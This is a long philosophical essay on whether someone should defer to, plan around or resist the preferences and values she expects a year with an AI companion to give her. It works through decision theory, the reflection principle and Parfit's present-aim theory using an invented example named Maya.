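# Endorsing the preferences you expect AI to give you: reasoned change, manipulation and addiction

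## The question and the distinctions it needs

People's wants, tastes and values change, and sometimes a person can see a change coming. A foreseen preference is one that she does not have now but expects to have later. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about how much such a preference should count in a present decision, mostly using examples like parenthood, religious conversion and addiction. Conversational AI has added a case that many people now face. Someone can expect that months of talking with an AI adviser, tutor or companion will change what she wants, and she has to decide whether to begin.

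Maya, an invented example, is in that position. She values her solitude and her friends, whom she sees most weeks. She is considering a year with an AI companion that would also act as her adviser. After talking to people who have done the same, she expects to end the year preferring the AI's company both to her friends' and to being alone. She also expects her political and moral views to change. She now wants her town to stay small and thinks she owes more to the people close to her than to strangers, but she predicts that in a year she will favour rapid building and think that strangers have an equal claim on her. She doesn't want these changes now, though she will probably be quite content with them once they have happened.

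Her forecast is plausible. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reported that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social engagement with AI. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for their next such conversation. They made that choice immediately afterwards, so the effect might have been brief, and the researchers then ran a month-long study with OpenAI. The closest match to Maya's year is *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people, though only 439 of the original 1,182 participants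 answered the second survey.

### Three decisions in one

Maya could endorse the preferences she expects the AI to give her in three ways, and each is a separate decision. She could adopt the later preferences now, and start favouring new building tonight because she will favour it in a year. She could keep her present preferences but give the later ones weight in today's choices, much as she might consider the tastes of a flatmate who moves in next month. Or she could consent to the process by going through with the year of conversation that will change her preferences.

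Answering yes to one of these questions does not commit someone to answering yes to the others. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023), a survey of the philosophical literature, gives the example of Luke, who wants to go on working but foresees that he will one day prefer to retire and fish. Luke can save money for the fishing without wanting to fish today, which gives the later preference weight without adopting it. He might also resent his future self and save less so that the fishing never happens. A person can also consent to a change without already adopting its result. A student may enrol in an ethics course expecting to leave it with different opinions, but she has no reason to hold those opinions before she has heard any arguments for them.

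The reverse can also happen. Maya might take her own forecast as a sign that the case for building is stronger than she had thought, change her mind immediately, and still refuse the year with the companion because she distrusts how it would persuade her about everything else. If her employer were going to install the AI regardless, she could object to the process and still plan sensibly for the preferences she expected to have.

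Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish meta-preferences, which concern what one's preferences are or will be, from "preference-change preferences", which concern how they form. A person may be happy with the preferences they end up with but object to how they came about, for instance through manipulation. So even if Maya decides that the later preferences would be good ones to have, whether she consents to the change is a separate question.

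### Preference, utility, credence, endorsement

A preference is a comparison between options. Maya prefers an evening with friends to an evening with the AI if she wants the first more, and she is indifferent if she wants them equally. Psychologists often use "desire" to mean wanting one thing, considered on its own. The distinction matters for Maya's forecast because she could go on liking her friends as much as she does now and still reverse her preference, if she came to enjoy the AI's company more. Strohmaier and Messerli treat preferences as mental states that cause choices, and reject an older view in economics that talk of preferences only describes what people choose. On their view, Maya might spend every evening with the AI because it is convenient, without ever coming to prefer it.

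Utility is a number that represents how much a person values an outcome at a given time. Credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's credence that the option will lead to that outcome. According to standard decision theory, a person should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

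A second-order preference is a preference about which preferences to have. The standard example is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's drug addict, who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. Maya has a second-order preference too, since she would rather not be someone who prefers an AI to her friends. To endorse a preference is to approve of it on reflection, not merely to have it. Some philosophers think that endorsing a preference is just having a second-order preference in its favour. Others doubt that second-order preferences deserve this special status and want a different account.

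Whichever account is right, whether someone endorses a preference can change over time. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, points out that second-order preferences often change along with first-order ones. Someone who does not want children may also be glad not to want them, but after adopting a child she wants the life of a parent and is glad to want it. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, similarly argue that a sustained relationship with an AI system shapes both the user's preferences and the perceptions she uses to judge the system. So Maya probably does not endorse her foreseen preferences today, but probably will next year.

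### Why decision theory leaves the matter open

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose Maya has a credence of 0.8 that the year will lead to a life centred on the AI, and 0.2 that she will keep her old life and merely gain a useful adviser. If she declines, she keeps her old life for certain. By her present lights the old life has a utility of 10, the AI-centred life 4, and the old life with an adviser 12. The expected utility of signing up is then

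0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6,

well short of the 10 she gets by declining. Now take the utilities she expects to have if the year changes her: 4 for the old life, 10 for the AI-centred one, 5 for the old life with an adviser. Signing up comes to

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9,

against 4 for declining. The credences are the same in both sums and the advice is opposite. (Only the comparisons within each set of numbers mean anything so far. Whether a 10 for the present Maya equals a 10 for the later one is a further problem.)

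Neither set of preferences is defective under the formal theory. The theory does place conditions on preferences, such as transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C), but Maya's rankings meet them both before and after the year. Under the theory, she should choose what she most prefers, but Pettigrew suggests that it doesn't specify which self's preferences to use.

Not everyone agrees that decision theory is silent here. Strohmaier and Messerli report that Yoaav Isaacs thinks the answer is easy. On his view, a person should maximise expected utility by her current credences and utilities, even if that means stopping her future self from getting what she wants. One defence of this rule is that decision theory is about choosing means to one's ends, and it makes little sense to choose means to ends one has not yet embraced. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang also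 denies that standard approaches are in trouble, at least when a later event that results from the choice transforms the chooser. She distinguishes these cases from those in which making the choice itself transforms the chooser. Maya's year seems to be the first kind, since the conversations would change her, rather than the act of signing.

Isaacs may well be right about what Maya should do. But his rule seems to add a premise to the arithmetic, which works equally well with either set of utilities. The premise is that only present ends count, and the other side disputes it.

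### New beliefs about means, new final values

Suppose Maya learns from her adviser that a certain diet works, and comes to prefer it. She already wanted to be healthy, and now has a new belief about how to get there. Suppose instead that over the year she stops caring about her health. Then one of her final values, the things she wants for their own sake, has changed. Strohmaier and Messerli call preferences like the one for the diet derived, and preferences like the one for health fundamental. In their example of a derived change, someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets learns that the left one has won and immediately prefers it, because she wanted a winning ticket all along.

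The distinction matters because a belief can be false. If Maya's new liking for the diet rests on a claim about its effects, she can check the claim, and she can ask now whether the evidence she expects to meet is likely to be good. It is much less clear how a final value could be mistaken. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, describe a view descended from David Hume's, that reason can criticise a preference only if it is inconsistent with others or derives from a mistaken belief. Opponents hold that some preferences, including final ones, are a kind of belief and can be assessed by reasons in the same way. A reader's view of this dispute will affect how much they think Maya could learn from the values she expects to have.

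Some economists have denied that final values change. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that apparent changes of taste, including addiction and fashion, come from stable preferences meeting new circumstances. Pettigrew illustrates the idea with a person who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety, but has always wanted whatever gives most physical pleasure. One could explain Maya's evenings the same way, by saying that she always wanted easy company and has found a better source of it. Her morals are harder to explain, because it is hard to see what steady underlying want would make her favour her friends this year and treat strangers as their equals the next. Strohmaier and Messerli add that a model with fixed preferences can usually be made to fit, but often only with assumptions as arbitrary as the change of taste they were meant to replace.

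Real cases tend to mix the two. A citizen may prefer democracy both for its own sake and because she believes it curbs corruption. Conversion mixes them more thoroughly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the case of Saul on the road to Damascus, who acquired new beliefs and with them a different way of living. Information can also change a final value without giving any reason for the change. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses all taste for company after a letter brings news of a death. The news does not show that parties are worth less than he thought.

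Maya's politics would probably be mixed in this way. Perhaps the AI persuades her that building lowers rents, and perhaps, after a year spent mostly indoors, she also cares less what the town looks like. She could try to tell the two changes apart by asking whether she would still favour building if the claim about rents turned out to be false. If she would, something besides a belief has changed. She can ask this today about her expected future self, although her answer will be a guess.

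### Speed, permanence and cause

Pettigrew sorts changes of preference by how fast they come, how long they last and what brings them about. He gives five examples.

| Speed | Duration | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Lasting | Nothing specific | Drifting from the political left to the right with age |
| Abrupt | Lasting | An outside event | Receiving a diagnosis of serious illness |
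| Abrupt | Lasting | One's own choice | Becoming a parent |
| Gradual | Lasting | One's own choice | Joining the police and growing more conformist |
| Abrupt | Short-lived | One's own choice | Logging on to social media for five minutes, then wanting thirty |

Maya most resembles the police recruit, who values self-direction and joins knowing that recruits nearly always take on the values of the job. Her change would be slow, so she may never reach an evening when it would be natural to stop and ask whether she still agrees with where she is going. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on transformative experience describes love in a similar way. No single step (a smile, a coffee, a dinner) is transformative, yet someone looking back over decades finds that she could not have imagined where the steps led.

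How long a change in preferences lasts affects whether people side with the earlier preference or the later one. Before logging on, the social media user ranks five minutes first, no time at all second and thirty minutes last. Once he is online, thirty minutes comes first, and when he logs off, the old ranking returns. Pettigrew observes that philosophers readily side with the earlier preference in temptations like this, but much less readily in the case of parenthood, where the new preference stays. Maya does not know which of these her case will resemble. Her taste for the AI's company might fade within weeks of cancelling the subscription, while her new moral views might stay for good. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as layered, from passing wants to abstract, relatively persistent values, and a year with an AI could change some layers and not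 others.

The cause column is hard to fill in for her. She would make the choice herself, as the recruit does, but the companion would take part in every later step. A company with its own interests would have trained the companion, and some of its influence might be closer to addiction than to persuasion.

### Four answers

Philosophers have offered four main answers to someone in Maya's position. She might defer to her later self, as she would to someone who knows something she doesn't. She might keep to her present values and plan around the later ones without giving them any authority over her today. She might weigh the utilities of her present and future selves, and perhaps her past ones, and act on some average of them. Or she might aspire, working to acquire values she only dimly understands now, for reasons that become clearer as she goes. Much of the disagreement is about whether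 the later Maya's approval is evidence that the change was good or just another effect of the change. The rest is about what separates reasoned change from manipulation, whether a preference born of addiction has any authority, and how much AI changes what people want.

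## The case for deferring to your future self

People often defer to someone who knows more than they do. A patient who hears that her doctor has ruled out a treatment usually drops the idea before she hears why. Maya's future self may similarly know better than she does now. After a year with the companion, she will know what spending time with the AI is like and will have spent many hours arguing about housing and morality, whereas tonight she has only guesses and other people's reports. So if she will prefer rapid building then, that may be evidence that it is better. The most developed argument for this starts with beliefs, because trusting one's later beliefs is easier to justify than trusting one's later values.

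### Why a learner should trust her later beliefs

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle in 1984 and defended it again in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995). Write P1(A) for a person's present credence in a claim A, and P2(A) for her credence at some later time. According to the principle,

P1(A | P2(A) = x) = x.

The vertical bar means "given that". Given that Maya will be 80% confident of A next week, she should be 80% confident of it now. If she doesn't know what she will think, her credence today should be the average of the credences she might end up with, each weighted by its probability.

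Suppose Maya is going to read a study next week on whether new building lowers rents. She thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the study will be favourable, which would leave her 0.8 confident that building lowers rents, and a 0.4 chance that it will be unfavourable, which would leave her 0.3 confident. By the rules of probability, her credence today must be

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6.

Now suppose she finds out, without seeing the study, that she will be at 0.8 next week. She can infer that the study is favourable, and she already thinks a favourable study would justify 0.8, so she has no reason to wait until next week to move to 0.8.

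Briggs (2009) proved the general result in *Distorted Reflection*. The proof requires some idealisation (for instance, that the person knows her own credences) and two conditions. She must be certain that she will conditionalise, which means that her new credence in A will equal her current credence in A given the evidence she receives. She must also be certain that whatever she accepts as evidence will be true. She will then reach a credence of x in A only if she gets evidence that, by her present standards, supports A to degree x. Learning her later credence therefore amounts to learning that such evidence exists.

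It follows that someone who expects only to learn cannot also expect to be persuaded out of her current opinion. In van Fraassen's example, a weather forecaster announces at six in the evening that the chance of rain is 50%, although under his own procedures every possible overnight update will bring the figure below 20% by morning. Nobody should rely on the evening forecast, and the forecaster should revise it. Van Fraassen argues more generally that a person's current opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold.

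Maya's moral views break this rule. Suppose she has a credence of 0.3 that strangers have an equal claim on her, and is sure that a year with the AI would raise it to about 0.8. Signing up cannot change whether strangers have that claim. If the year consisted only of learning, she should expect her credence to be 0.3, on average, at the end of it. So she may be neglecting evidence she already has, that people much like her found the arguments convincing, in which case she should move towards 0.8 tonight. Otherwise, she must not believe that the year would consist only of learning.

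A defender of deference would urge her to move. Briggs makes a similar argument about a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has made a great discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt theirs within three months, and are right to. Briggs thinks the scientist should doubt her hypothesis today, before the evidence against it has arrived, if she really expects that evidence to be sound and expects to judge it well.

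### From beliefs to desires

Desires can respond to information too. Schwarz, in *Desire Reflection*, considers someone who knows that tomorrow she will learn something that makes her desperate to travel to Hamilton at the weekend. She doesn't know what it is, but it seems she should already want to go. Writing D1(A) for how desirable she finds A now and D2(A) for how desirable she will find it later, the principle is

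D1(A | D2(A) = x) = x.

Schwarz derives this from the reflection principle for beliefs. If she will desire the trip to degree x as a rational response to new information, then she must be going to learn something that, by her present standards, makes the trip desirable to degree x. Knowing this is enough for her to desire it to degree x now. Schwarz requires that the change come from relevant evidence and not from "knocks on the head".

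Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, uses a different formula:

D1(A) = E1(D2(A)).

E1 stands for the average that she now expects, so her present desire for A should equal the average of the desires she may later have for it. Arntzenius's motive is that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her own decision. Imagine someone with a standing order for orange juice who would pay ten cents today to have coffee the day after tomorrow, but knows that tomorrow she will pay ten cents to switch back. She would end up with the same juice and twenty cents less. She could of course see this coming and refuse to pay the first ten cents, but Arntzenius still finds such a foreseeable reversal worrying. (He developed the principle for a dispute about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone has already predicted what the chooser will do.)

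Schwarz's lottery example shows that the expectation version is wrong. A woman can pay $1 for a ticket that gives her a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Because of an administrative error, she also has a 0.0001 chance of winning the $1,000 without a ticket. The expected value of buying is 0.5 × $999 − 0.5 × $1 = $499, and the expected value of not buying is ten cents, so she should buy. Later, having forgotten whether she bought a ticket, she learns whether she won. Whether she won or lost, she will hope that she didn't buy one, because she would then be a dollar better off. So she should buy the ticket even though she can be certain in advance that she will later hope she didn't.

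The expectation version greatly overvalues not buying. If she is confident that she will buy, she thinks there is about a 50% chance that she will later value not having bought at $1,000, so the average is around $500, when the true value is ten cents. The error comes from weighting by her 50% chance of winning with a ticket, when somebody who doesn't buy hardly ever wins.

The conditional version still holds. Suppose that she will later place a value of $1,000 on not having bought. That happens only if she wins, so the relevant prospect is winning without having paid, and she already values that at $1,000. But the inference from "I will certainly wish I hadn't" to "I shouldn't" fails. Likewise, even if Maya were certain to be glad of the year afterwards, that alone would not show that she should begin it.

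Both principles also allow ordinary changes of taste. In a footnote, Arntzenius points out that someone may like bananas today and know that she will like oranges tomorrow. His principle only rules out wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that lunch. Similarly, Maya could be happy for her later self to have whatever company she enjoys then. Housing is different, because her present and later selves disagree about the same town in the same year.

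Arntzenius's best argument for deference involves a friend who starts with the same beliefs and utilities as you, then learns something more, but is allowed only to advise you what to do. It would be strange to ignore the advice, and a later self who has merely learned more facts is like that friend. But the argument depends on the friend having the same utilities, so it covers whatever part of Maya's change comes from learning about rents, but not the part that comes from caring less what the town looks like. Schwarz makes the same restriction explicit in a later post, *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, where he compares what an agent should do given different beliefs while holding her basic desires fixed.

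### Values as opinions about what is valuable

Deference could extend to final values if those were a kind of belief as well. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) sets out this position in detail but does not accept it. Its defender, whom he calls the objectivist, thinks there is one correct utility function and that a person's own utilities are her best estimates of it. The value she gives an outcome is the average of the values it might objectively have, weighted by her credence in each. When her values change, she has changed her opinion about what is valuable. New parents sometimes talk this way when they say that holding their baby taught them how important family is.

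Pettigrew's example is Effie, who is twenty and wondering whether to join the army. She is indifferent now. She knows that by thirty she will either greatly admire a military career or think very little of it, that each is equally likely, and that enlisting would make no difference to which happens. As an objectivist would describe her, she is unsure whether a soldier's life is objectively worth 9 or 1. A civilian life is worth 5 in either case. At twenty she gives each possibility a credence of 0.5, so enlisting is worth

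0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.

If she comes to admire the army, her credence will be 0.9 that a soldier's life is worth 9 and 0.1 that it is worth 1, so enlisting will be worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 to her. If she comes to think little of the army, the two credences will swap and enlisting will be worth 1.8 to her.

| Effie | Credence that a soldier's life is worth 9 | Value of enlisting | Value of civilian life |
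|---|---|---|---|
| At 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| At 30, admiring the army | 0.9 | 8.2 | 5 |
| At 30, thinking little of it | 0.1 | 1.8 | 5 |

(The manuscript gives other figures for civilian life at thirty, but they conflict with its own assumption that civilian life is worth 5 whichever view is correct.) The average of the two later values of enlisting is 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 5, which is the value Effie gives it at twenty. She doesn't have to decide whose values to use, because her own already average her later selves' values in the right proportions. Pettigrew proves that this holds for anyone who satisfies the reflection principle and treats the question of which values are correct as independent of how the world will turn out.

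Effie's case is easy because she doesn't know which way she will change. If she knew that she would come to admire the army, and trusted the process that would change her mind, she would have to raise her credence to 0.9 and value enlisting at 8.2 now. For an objectivist, then, someone who foresees a change in her values and trusts how it will come about should already hold the new values. This is the strongest form of deference, and for Maya's three decisions it is a reason to adopt her later preferences now.

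Many philosophers believe David Lewis proved that desires cannot match beliefs about goodness in the way the objectivist describes without contradicting Bayesian decision theory. In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson reply that Lewis's proof relies on a condition that is inconsistent with the version of the theory he was using. If they are right, the proof does not refute the objectivist.

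### When the later self is irrational or forgetful

The reflection principle runs into obvious trouble when people can foresee becoming less rational. Pettigrew imagines having just eaten magic mushrooms that have not yet taken effect. He knows from experience that in ten minutes he will be very confident that he is floating in outer space. The principle implies that he should be very confident of it now, which is absurd.

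Forgetting causes a different problem. Briggs discusses William Talbott's example in which you are eating spaghetti and know that you will one day forget this dinner. You will remember only that you eat spaghetti about one night in ten, so your later credence that you had it tonight will be 0.1. It would be a mistake to adopt that credence now, when you can see the spaghetti in front of you.

Elga (2007) explains in *Reflection and Disagreement* that the two cases go wrong for different reasons. Deferring fully to a weather forecaster means trusting both her information and her judgement. A drunk forecaster may have excellent information but judge it badly, while a sober one may judge well but not know that you have secretly been seeding the clouds. The sober forecaster's forecast is still useful, but you need the one she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga thinks you should treat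 a later self who will have forgotten things the same way, deferring to what she would think if she still had the information you have now.

This correction matters for Maya because, after a year of seeing little of her friends, she may only faintly remember what a good evening with them was like. Her later preference for the AI would then partly reflect lost information. She should ask what she would prefer if she knew the AI's company as well as she will then and her friends' company as well as she does now. Her later self also has reason not to dismiss what she has forgotten. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that people should keep beliefs that their earlier evidence supported, even if their later evidence does not. On an objectivist view, Maya's high opinion of her friendships could be such a belief.

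To handle cases of bad judgement, Pettigrew considers a weaker principle called weak reflection, which requires a person to match her later credences only if she knows that they will be rational and that she will reach them by a rational process. This deals with the mushroom case and also gives an answer for Fernando, whose pension scheme offers him a binding choice to send 10% of his payments to effective charities once he retires. He wants to accept, but he knows that by retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew suggests that most people will see this change as irrational drift and not as the result of learning anything, so Fernando should ignore it and sign.

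That verdict seems too quick. The retired Fernando might say that he has finally understood what he owes his children, and that his younger self had the distorted view. His two selves would disagree about whether his later values are rational, and the younger one is judging by his own standards. Weak reflection is a sensible rule, but it does little to help someone who doesn't already know which changes are rational.

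Van Fraassen would rather not weaken the principle. He imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that her own diet will have that deficiency for the next five years. He thinks she should first resolve to change her mind only for good reasons, and to discount any growing sympathy for materialism as she would discount a faulty instrument, rather than conclude that she will become a materialist. If the deficiency is too strong for that, he says, the resulting belief will not count as her opinion, so the principle won't apply to it.

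Maya could make the same resolution, and probably should. But a year of friendly conversation might gently change her preferences a great deal without her ever losing control. Van Fraassen recognises that infatuation, fatigue and alcohol also fall somewhere between full control and its loss. His defence is weakest in these cases, because a person may sincerely resolve to follow only good reasons and not notice when she has stopped.

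Briggs has a way to handle such mixed cases without an all-or-nothing verdict. Let D be the amount by which the person expects her later credence x to exceed what her evidence will really support. Then

P1(A | P2(A) = x) = x − D.

Suppose your friend Persi, a magician, is about to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, but he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he says heads, there is a 0.9 chance that he knows and a 0.05 chance that he doesn't know but has guessed correctly. So if you learn now that you will be certain of heads, you should be only 95% confident of it, because that is all the evidence supports. You can discount a later opinion and still learn a good deal from it. How much Maya should discount hers depends on how the AI persuades people, and she knows far less about that than you know about Persi.

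### A later self who is rational but no wiser

You may have nothing to learn from your later self, even if that self is perfectly rational. Fernando's partner Franklin can send 10% of his pension to health charities, send it to educational charities, or keep it. He prefers health, then education, then keeping the money. He knows that by retirement he will put education first, as many of his relatives and acquaintances have done. He thinks that both rankings are reasonable and that he will move from one to the other in a reasonable way. Weak reflection implies that he should put education first today, but Pettigrew thinks few people would agree.

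His explanation is that evidence sometimes permits more than one response. Suppose that the data on a possible stock market crash support any credence between 0.44 and 0.47. Someone who drifts from 0.45 to 0.46 over two hours, without learning anything, has done nothing wrong at any point, even if she knew at 0.45 that she would soon be at 0.46. Reflection is plausible when a later self is better informed, which hers is not. A philosopher who thinks that evidence always supports exactly one credence would reject the example, but that is a strong claim to make about the stock market and an even stronger one to make about charities.

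Pettigrew argues that Franklin should treat his forecast as evidence whose force depends on the circumstances. He borrows a case from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec, in which ten people in a room judge a series of hypotheses from the same evidence. Nine of them always agree and are always right. The tenth is always wrong, and nobody can predict who it will be. You judge a hypothesis true, so you are 90% confident of it. Then you ask one other person at random. If she disagrees, one of you is the odd one out, and it is equally likely to be either of you, so your confidence should fall to 50%. If she agrees, neither of you is the odd one out, so your confidence should rise to 100%, higher than either of you had alone. Pettigrew points out that the other nine could be your own future selves.

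So the objectivist ends up choosing by her present credences, once she has taken her forecast into account. She may adopt the later opinion, move partway towards it, or stay where she is. Elga, too, thinks that complete deference is hardly ever right. If a trusted forecaster announced that it would rain aubergines tomorrow, you would conclude that she had gone mad. Similarly, if Maya foresaw that the year would leave her indifferent to whether her friends lived or died, she should take that as evidence against the companion rather than against her friends.

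### Without objective value

Pettigrew rejects objectivism because it requires too many facts about value. He accepts that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger. But the objectivist solution also requires a fact about whether a life among books is better than a life in the countryside, and about exactly how much better. It is hard to believe that someone who weighs the two lives differently has made a mistake.

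Without such facts, a later self is no longer an informant about what is worth wanting, but someone with different values. Pettigrew considers one person deciding for a group. If everyone shares the same values but has different beliefs, she can listen to them all, update her own beliefs and act on those. The others may think she got it wrong, but she hasn't been unfair to them, since they were all trying to find out the same thing. If their values differ and she acts only on her own, they can complain of unfairness however carefully she listened. On this view, the later Maya may still have a claim to be counted, perhaps through a weighted average of her present and future selves, but that would be a reason for compromise, not deference.

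Maya still has some reasons to defer. She can trust later preferences that come from better beliefs about means, as with building and rents. Her forecast is also evidence about what she will enjoy, which matters to her now if she cares about enjoying her evenings next year. And she might think that there is an objective truth about what people owe to strangers but not about whether quiet evenings are better than conversation. She could then treat the moral views she expects to hold as evidence about what is right, while treating her expected liking for the AI's company as only a fact about her future.

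### What deference asks of Maya

Briggs has an example close to Maya's situation. An agnostic is considering enrolling at William James University, where all the professors think that belief can be a matter of will. She is 90% confident that studying there would turn her into a believer in God. If she thinks the university would corrupt her standards, she has no reason to become more confident now that God exists. If she thinks it would teach her to notice evidence she has been missing, she has a reason, and under Briggs's principle she should already be 90% confident, given that she will be. If she expects some of each, she should partly defer to her future self. Her forecast is the same in all three cases, so she cannot use it to work out which one she is in.

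Maya therefore needs a reason to trust the process that doesn't depend on the views it would give her. It would help to know whether the companion changes people's minds more often when its arguments are good than when they are bad. If users came to agree with their AI about building whichever side it took, their change of mind would be evidence about the AI and not about housing. The people she talked to cannot settle this by saying they are happy with their new views.

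She can also ask for the arguments tonight. If there are good reasons to think that strangers have an equal claim on her, most of them can probably be written down, and she can judge them with her present values and her memory of her friends intact. If they convince her, she doesn't need to rely on the forecast. If they don't, and she still expects to be convinced in a year, she should ask what the months in between would add. They may add experience that no summary can give her, such as living with a companion that is always available. They may also add repetition, or fondness for whoever is doing the arguing, and she has no reason to defer to a preference that comes from those.

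## The case for standing by your present values

Maya expects to prefer the AI's company in a year. People who think she should stand by her present values compare this to expecting a flood in her town, which would give her reason to prepare for the flood but not to want it. They think that, apart from any evidence behind the change, the fact that she will have this preference gives her no more reason to share it now than a stranger's fondness for AI companions would.

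### Reasons that start from present aims

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit set out the present-aim theory, on which a person's reasons depend on her aims when she acts. On the instrumental version, she has most reason to do what would best fulfil her present desires, whatever they are. On the deliberative version, her reasons depend on what she would want at that moment if she knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences. The critical version, which Parfit prefers, adds that some desires are irrational in themselves and that others may be rationally required. On this version, a man who wants to be in great pain next month, knowing that he will hate it and gain nothing from it, has an irrational desire even if he has his facts right.

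The present-aim theory's main rival is the self-interest theory, on which each person should do whatever would be best for herself over her whole life. If getting what she wants is best for her, she must give her present and future desires equal weight. Maya's later liking for the AI would then count tonight as much as an equally strong desire she already has. On the present-aim theory, it counts only if something she cares about now makes it matter.

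The philosopher Bernard Williams reached a similar view by thinking about how people deliberate. A person has to deliberate from her present projects and attachments, which are a large part of why she cares about having a future at all. Maya can't survey all the people she might become and pick the best set of values from a neutral standpoint, because she would have to compare them using values she already has.

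Past desires provide another argument. From the age of seven until he was twenty-four, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, without ever deciding that poetry mattered less. If all the desires of a lifetime counted equally, he would still have had a strong reason to write poems when he no longer wanted to. Most people find that hard to believe. If he may ignore a desire because it is past, it is not obvious why Maya must respect one she doesn't have yet.

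A defender of the self-interest theory might answer that it is irrational to care when something happens. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, describes a patient who wakes in hospital unsure whether he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday, which he has forgotten, or will have one hour of it later today. Nearly everyone in his position would hope for the ten hours yesterday, which means they care about timing. The self-interest theory allows a person to care more about her own pain than about somebody else's, even though the other person's pain is no less painful. So the fact that a pain is no less painful for being far off in time doesn't show that it is irrational to care when it happens.

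This parallel makes the middle position look unstable, but Maya could conclude either that only her present aims count or that everyone's do. Anyone who already accepts complete impartiality will draw the second conclusion.

### Why values differ from tastes

Defenders of present values can let Maya's later tastes count tonight, since she presumably wants her evenings next year to be pleasant. Values are harder to treat this way. Parfit discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity, risk and strong emotions but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. Nagel thought the young man could treat both sets of values as preferences and make sure he could still lead a respectable life later. Or he could be so sure that the later values are worthless that he gives them no weight.

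Parfit argues that the first response makes no sense for someone who thinks values can be better or worse justified. The young man would have to hesitate before signing a petition, in case it embarrassed his conservative middle-aged self. He would be giving values he finds contemptible the same weight as values he finds justified. Parfit compares values to beliefs. Someone can sensibly say that a claim is true although she may one day stop believing it, but not that it is true although she doesn't believe it now. Similarly, Maya can think that she owes more to her friends than to strangers and that in a year she will wrongly deny it.

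If Maya expects to grow wiser, Parfit argues, she has in effect already changed her mind, because thinking that a particular later view will be better justified means holding that view now. The objectivist said something close to this in favour of deference. The two sides agree about changes that Maya trusts, and disagree only when she doesn't trust the change or doubts that there is any fact for her later self to have discovered.

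Maya might worry that it is arrogant to assume she is right tonight. Parfit admits he is torn about this, but points out that the worry doesn't favour her later self in particular. If modesty requires her to give weight to other views, it requires her to do so for everyone who is as likely to be right as she is, including her friends and the neighbours who oppose the new building, and her future self is just one more person with a view. This may be the best argument on this side of the dispute, because it gives her future self no special authority even if Maya is fallible.

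### The young Russian

Parfit's best-known example of someone who acts against his later values is a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of the man who is asking as a corrupted later self.

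In middle age, the husband asks his wife to go against the promise she made him when he was young. Ordinarily, the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. A general may order his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order, but if he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. People make an exception when something clouds the person's judgement, as when a smoker who made a friend promise to withhold cigarettes pleads for one. But if the husband is thinking clearly, his wife can consider herself bound only if, in some sense, he is not the man she made the promise to. Parfit finds this intelligible because he thinks that the psychological connections between a person's earlier and later life come in degrees, and that no deeper fact makes someone the same person throughout. She loves the young man she married, and may feel that giving in would betray him.

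*Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the case is more complicated than this and that it might be very hard to live in a world where people thought that way. The middle-aged husband will certainly feel that he is the one losing an estate. But for the young man's case, it is enough that he believes the land should go to the peasants and can see that he may later stand in the way, whether or not his later self is a different person.

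Maya's position is easier than his in one respect. His ideals may fade whatever he does, so he has to thwart a later self who will probably exist. Maya's preferences will change largely as a result of the year with the companion, so if she declines it, there will probably be no later Maya who longs for the AI's company and can't have it.

### Does this treat the future self as unreal?

Nagel thought that this approach justifies absurd behaviour. If reasons come only from present desires, someone who isn't hungry has no reason to pack a lunch, even though she knows she will be very hungry by one o'clock. She may also have reason to start something she will later have every reason to undo. In Nagel's view, reasons are timeless, so a reason she will have later already bears on what she should do now. He argued that anyone who denies this treats their future self as less real than their present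 self.

MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, replies that a theory based on desires can explain why prudence is rational when it is. A person who wants her later life to go well has a present reason to arrange for at least some of her later wants to be satisfied. She may also need to satisfy a later want to achieve something she wants now, as when she will need lunch to be able to spend the afternoon writing.

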